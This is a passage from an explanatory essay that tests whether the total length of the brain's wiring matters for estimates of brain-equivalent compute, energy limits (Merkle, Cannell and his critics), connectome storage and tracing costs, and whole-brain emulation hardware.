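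Those 10²⁶ operations are 100 times the lifetime anchor if the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They equal one lifetime at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 10,000 lifetimes at 10¹³. We can't use the training totals to work out which rate is right, because the models don't work or learn as brains do. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only one you know of is the old one across the river. You can count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but a different design might need far fewer.

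Developers have since moved to measures that don't involve the brain. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and listed the measure's drawbacks, including that it doesn't depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

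## Where does the length of the wiring matter for machines?

AI Impacts added up the length of the brain's fibres to judge how many resources a brain-like machine would need to move information, compared with computing on it. In a brain, wiring takes up space, uses energy and adds a risk of errors. In a computer, the energy would go into sending signals along the connections.

The total alone can't answer the question, whether it is the 850,000 kilometres that AI Impacts published or the revised range of 1.4 to 4.3 million. McCaslin wrote that the lengths "can't really tell you anything on their own". In some brain-like designs long-distance communication would be the main limit, and in others it would be trivial compared with short-distance communication. AI Impacts expected the lengths to be most useful for massively parallel machines, in combination with estimates of how much information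 the fibres carry. The energy cost, for example, is

power = length × bits per second × energy per bit per unit of length.

A fibre that carries no signals adds nothing to this sum, however long it is.

### The price of an impulse per millimetre

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) started from the last factor. He considered a myelinated axon, in which the impulse jumps between gaps in the myelin called nodes of Ranvier. At each jump, the axon's membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and this uses energy.

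| Input | Merkle's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the brain | 10 watts | 25 watts in the 1985 edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, rounded down because not all of it goes into computing |
| Voltage | 0.11 volts | 60 millivolts across the resting membrane plus about 50 from the difference in sodium concentration, from a textbook on ion channels |
| Capacitance of a node | 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads | 30 square micrometres of membrane at 1 microfarad per square centimetre |
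| Capacitance of the myelinated stretch | 6 × 10⁻¹³ farads | 500 times as long as the node, with 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, from two textbooks |
| Distance between nodes | 1 mm | General anatomy, no specific source |
| Distance between synapses | 1 mm | His own estimate |

The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so one jump costs

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

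Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, so all impulses together can travel 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second. With one synapse per millimetre, the limit is also 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second.

Merkle's node is too large for most axons in human white matter. With 30 square micrometres of membrane and a length of 2 micrometres, it would fit an axon almost 5 micrometres thick, while most are thinner than 1 micrometre. But thin axons have more nodes per millimetre, which largely makes up for the smaller size of each node. An axon 0.6 micrometres thick with a node every 0.1 millimetres would need about half as much energy per millimetre as Merkle estimated.

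The distance between synapses is a much weaker input. Merkle found no measurement of it in neuroscience texts, so he estimated it from how fast people see. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and the signal probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time. This gives a spacing of about 1 millimetre along a single path. But an impulse reaches synapses on every branch of an axon, so the number of operations depends on how closely synapses sit along the whole axon. In mouse cortex the interval is about 5.7 micrometres, roughly 1/175 of Merkle's estimate.

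Replacing 1 millimetre with 5.7 micrometres would raise the limit to 3.5 × 10¹⁷, but the calculation would then mix two kinds of fibre, because a myelinated stretch can't form synapses. An axon without myelin has far more exposed membrane to recharge. For one 0.3 micrometres thick, the same formula gives about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per millimetre, ten times Merkle's figure.

| Type of fibre | Distance between synapses | Limit, synaptic operations per second |
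|---|---|---|
| Myelinated (Merkle) | 1 mm | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Myelinated | 0.1 mm | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Without myelin, 0.3 µm thick | 0.0057 mm | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

This calculation does not use the total length of the brain's fibres, but that length is useful for checking the result. At the higher figure for energy per millimetre, 10 watts would carry impulses a total of 1.75 × 10¹⁴ millimetres per second. If the brain has 2.6 million kilometres of axon, the middle revised estimate, that is 67 impulses per second in every axon, whereas estimates from the brain's energy use allow an average of one or fewer. A threefold error in length would change the 67 to about 20 or 200, so Merkle's limit is very loose either way. He partly expected this, because he had left out other factors that raise the energy an impulse needs.

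### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, used wiring energy to argue that the brain's energy efficiency is already close to what physics allows. That would leave hardware little room to improve by the time it catches up. If brains instead wasted most of their energy, computers could go on improving long after they matched us, and AI might then advance very quickly.

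His starting point is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Reliable signalling takes more than this minimum, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit. Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pay that price to pass the bit on. For a million kilometres of axon and dendrite, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying 10 bits per second, he gets

10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

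The brain runs on roughly 10 watts by his reckoning, so its wiring would be within about a factor of ten of the limit.

This step depends on measured fibre length. The revised range would give 1.4 to 4.3 watts and make the brain look even closer to the limit. The bit rate is at least as uncertain as the length. Cannell estimates that the average synapse transmits about 0.5 signals per second, so each signal would have to carry 20 bits to reach 10 bits per second. He allows for lower rates or less reliable signals, which bring the result down to 0.1 watts.

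He also uses the length to estimate how small a brain could be. A wire with a cross-section of 1 square nanometre and a length of 10¹⁸ nanometres would fill a millionth of a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, so the brain could be at most 100 times narrower in each direction. Tripling the length lowers that factor only to about 70, because the calculation takes a cube root. His estimates for synapses, signal speed and cooling don't use the total length.

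Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) invited people to test the argument, and the most damaging replies concerned the tiles. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, pointed out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy per unit of distance. All the digital information on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. In a short metal wire, the voltage rises along the whole length practically at once, so the bit is not copied from one nanometre to the next.

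Byrnes explains the losses in real chips by their voltage. Ordinary transistors need around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so chips spend

(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times as much on their wires as they would at the lower voltage. Avoiding this would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a new type of switch. Byrnes considers both possible in principle but isn't counting on either. Chips happen to lose about as much energy as Cannell's supposed minimum, and Byrnes regards this as a coincidence.

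One of the prize winners worked out a counterexample, which Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reprints. Send 1 watt at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, and 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is

0.906 / (160 billion × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

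Cannell's range for the minimum is 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he argued that his model also predicts the right capacitance for a wire, which he thought was unlikely to be chance. But the minimum can't be right, even if the capacitance is, because an existing cable uses less than a hundredth of that energy.

An axon isn't a metal cable, and it uses energy at every step, so this doesn't tell us how efficient axons are. Merkle's figure is more relevant. He calculated that an impulse in a myelinated axon uses 5 femtojoules per millimetre, which is below Cannell's minimum if the impulse carries at least one bit. Cannell cites the figure as support because it is only about twice the bare Landauer limit per nanometre. But it conflicts with his claim that reliable signals need 10 to 100 femtojoules, unless what Merkle left out makes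 up the difference.

A commenter in the prize thread doubted that synapses work anywhere near the minimum energy for one signal, since each signal uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules and sends thousands of ions through the membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse not only passes on a bit but also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it. He estimated that multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers. Whether synapses are near the minimum therefore depends on how much of that precision the brain needs, and fibre length has no bearing on it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert, a specialist in the physics of computation, expected signalling along axons to be very far from the theoretical limits.

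Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's view but came to consider the tile model "likely invalid", though he stressed that he was a layman. It isn't clear that the dispute matters much. Byrnes noted in the prize thread that a server with human abilities could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. Cannell answered that power would limit how many such servers the world could run, but agreed that chip supply was by far the tighter limit at the time.

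One of Cannell's examples survives the criticism because it uses what chips actually lose and not a theoretical minimum. Suppose a chip has to read 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away for every step of a brain-sized network. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre,

10¹⁵ × 30 mm × 10⁻¹³ joules = 3,000 joules per step,

or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. The brain stores connection strengths in the synapses themselves and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, about 10,000 times less information. This comes closest to answering what AI Impacts asked, and the only length in it is the 3 centimetres between a chip and its memory.

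### Storing and imaging a brain

Researchers who want to map a whole brain must first store images of it. The number of image points depends on the brain's volume and the resolution, not on how many neurons or how much fibre the images show. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the images would take up about 1 exabyte for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Nowinski's *From the synaptome to the connectome* (2025) gives 5.6 zettabytes for a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres, and 1,000 times as much at 1 nanometre.

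Imaging time follows the same rule. Nowinski quotes an estimate of 17 million years for a human brain by a method that researchers had used on fruit flies, but hopes that X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, will cut this to a few years. With such X-rays, researchers have already imaged a whole brain in about 16 hours at a resolution of 25 micrometres. A resolution of 10 nanometres is 2,500 times finer in each direction, so it requires

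2,500³ ≈ 16 billion

times as many image points. At the same number of points per second, the scan would take about 29 million years. The hope therefore rests on much faster scanning, and a better count of neurons or fibres wouldn't change it.

The finished wiring diagram needs far less storage than the images, and its size does depend on the neuron count. In his 2025 study, Nowinski estimates the storage for 86 or 100 billion neurons with 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 synapses each. As in his 2024 study, he multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and halves the result to avoid counting synapses twice.

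The simplest of his six models needs 38 bytes for each synapse and 16 for each branching point of the fibres, and he assumes there are about as many branching points as synapses. The most detailed model also records the thickness of the fibres and two extra points per branch to show its curve, which brings the total to 146 bytes per synapse.

Nowinski's published totals contain an arithmetic mistake. Half of 86 billion, multiplied by 1,000, is 43 trillion, but he writes 430 billion and then treats it as 0.43 petabytes when he multiplies by the bytes per branching point. This makes everything except the synapses ten times too large. The table gives his totals and the corrected ones, each from the simplest to the most detailed model.

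| Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Published, petabytes | Corrected, petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion | 1,000 | 8.5–45 | 2.3–6.3 |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 9.9–52 | 2.7–7.3 |
| 86 billion | 10,000 | 85–450 | 23–63 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 99–523 | 27–73 |
| 86 billion | 30,000 | 255–1,349 | 70–188 |
| 100 billion | 30,000 | 297–1,569 | 81–219 |

The number of synapses per neuron affects the total most, changing it by a factor of 30, compared with 2.7 for the choice of model and only 1.16 for the neuron count. The correction also matters more than the neuron count. Nowinski concludes that the diagram would fit on today's most powerful supercomputers only with 1,000 synapses per neuron, but the simplest model with 10,000 would also fit into the 37 petabytes of flash memory he gives for the supercomputer Frontier. With the 242 trillion synapses that Martins and colleagues give for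 the whole brain, the diagram would need 13 to 35 petabytes.

None of the six models uses fibre length as an input. They store a branch as its end points and at most two points in between, so a branch 5 centimetres long takes up no more storage than one of 50 micrometres.

### Tracing and running it

Tracing the fibres has been much more expensive than photographing them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and paying people to check the traced fibres would cost $7 to $21 billion. For a mouse brain of 70 million neurons, the checking would cost $100 to $300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the original roundworm map and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human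 brain would cost $8.6 trillion if it has 86 billion neurons and $10 trillion if it has 100 billion.

Applying one species' price per neuron to another is risky, because a human neuron has far more fibre to follow than a neuron in a larva a few millimetres long. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that checking remains a bottleneck because mammalian neurons are large and complex in shape.

Schons now thinks that a map of the mouse brain is possible in about five years for $100 million. Scaling that cost by the number of neurons gives about $120 billion for a human brain, while scaling it by the volume of image data gives $200 to $280 billion. These estimates differ by a factor of about two, whereas the projected cost of the mouse map has fallen by a factor of at least 70. Part of the saving would come from protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of colours. Software can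 then match two pieces of the same axon without following every micrometre between them, so the cost should depend less on length.

Once there is a map of the brain, the hardware needed to run an emulation (a computer model that reproduces the brain's inner workings) depends mostly on the number of neurons and synapses. Schons allows 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory for a fairly simple model of a neuron, or 0.09 to 8.6 petabytes for 86 billion neurons. He estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest possible model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors. Assuming 100 billion neurons instead would raise that to about 23,000.

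In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. They had to limit the model to an average of 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and they guessed much of the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons says such simulations are slow mainly because the processors spend most of their time moving data rather than computing.

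An emulation needs the lengths of individual connections because they help determine when signals arrive. An impulse covers 10 centimetres in 1 millisecond at 100 metres per second, but takes 100 milliseconds at 1 metre per second. Knowing the total length of all fibres doesn't help set these delays.

### What would a threefold error in length change?

The answer would change for storage if the map had to record the exact course of every fibre. Suppose it stored one point per micrometre at 16 bytes each. The middle revised total of 2.9 million kilometres would then need

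2.9 × 10¹⁵ points × 16 bytes ≈ 46 petabytes.

If the true length were a third of that, the map would need 15 petabytes and fit on Frontier. If the length were three times that, the map would need about 140 petabytes.

The length of the wiring would also affect estimates of the work needed to trace it, if researchers estimated that work by the millimetre. The software that traced a block of mouse cortex in 2019 made 12.8 errors per millimetre of axon. At that rate, 2.6 million kilometres of axon would contain about 33 trillion errors, or 11 or 100 trillion if the length were wrong by a factor of three. Estimating by volume avoids this problem as long as the test tissue resembles the human brain. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, so 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 18 billion hours. If human tissue had three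 times as much fibre per cubic millimetre as the tissue used to measure that speed, the work would probably take about three times as long.

A threefold error in the wiring length would change Cannell's 1 watt to 0.3 or 3 watts, which matters less to his argument than the dispute over whether his minimum exists. It would not change Merkle's limit, the imaging time, Nowinski's storage totals or the number of processors needed for an emulation.
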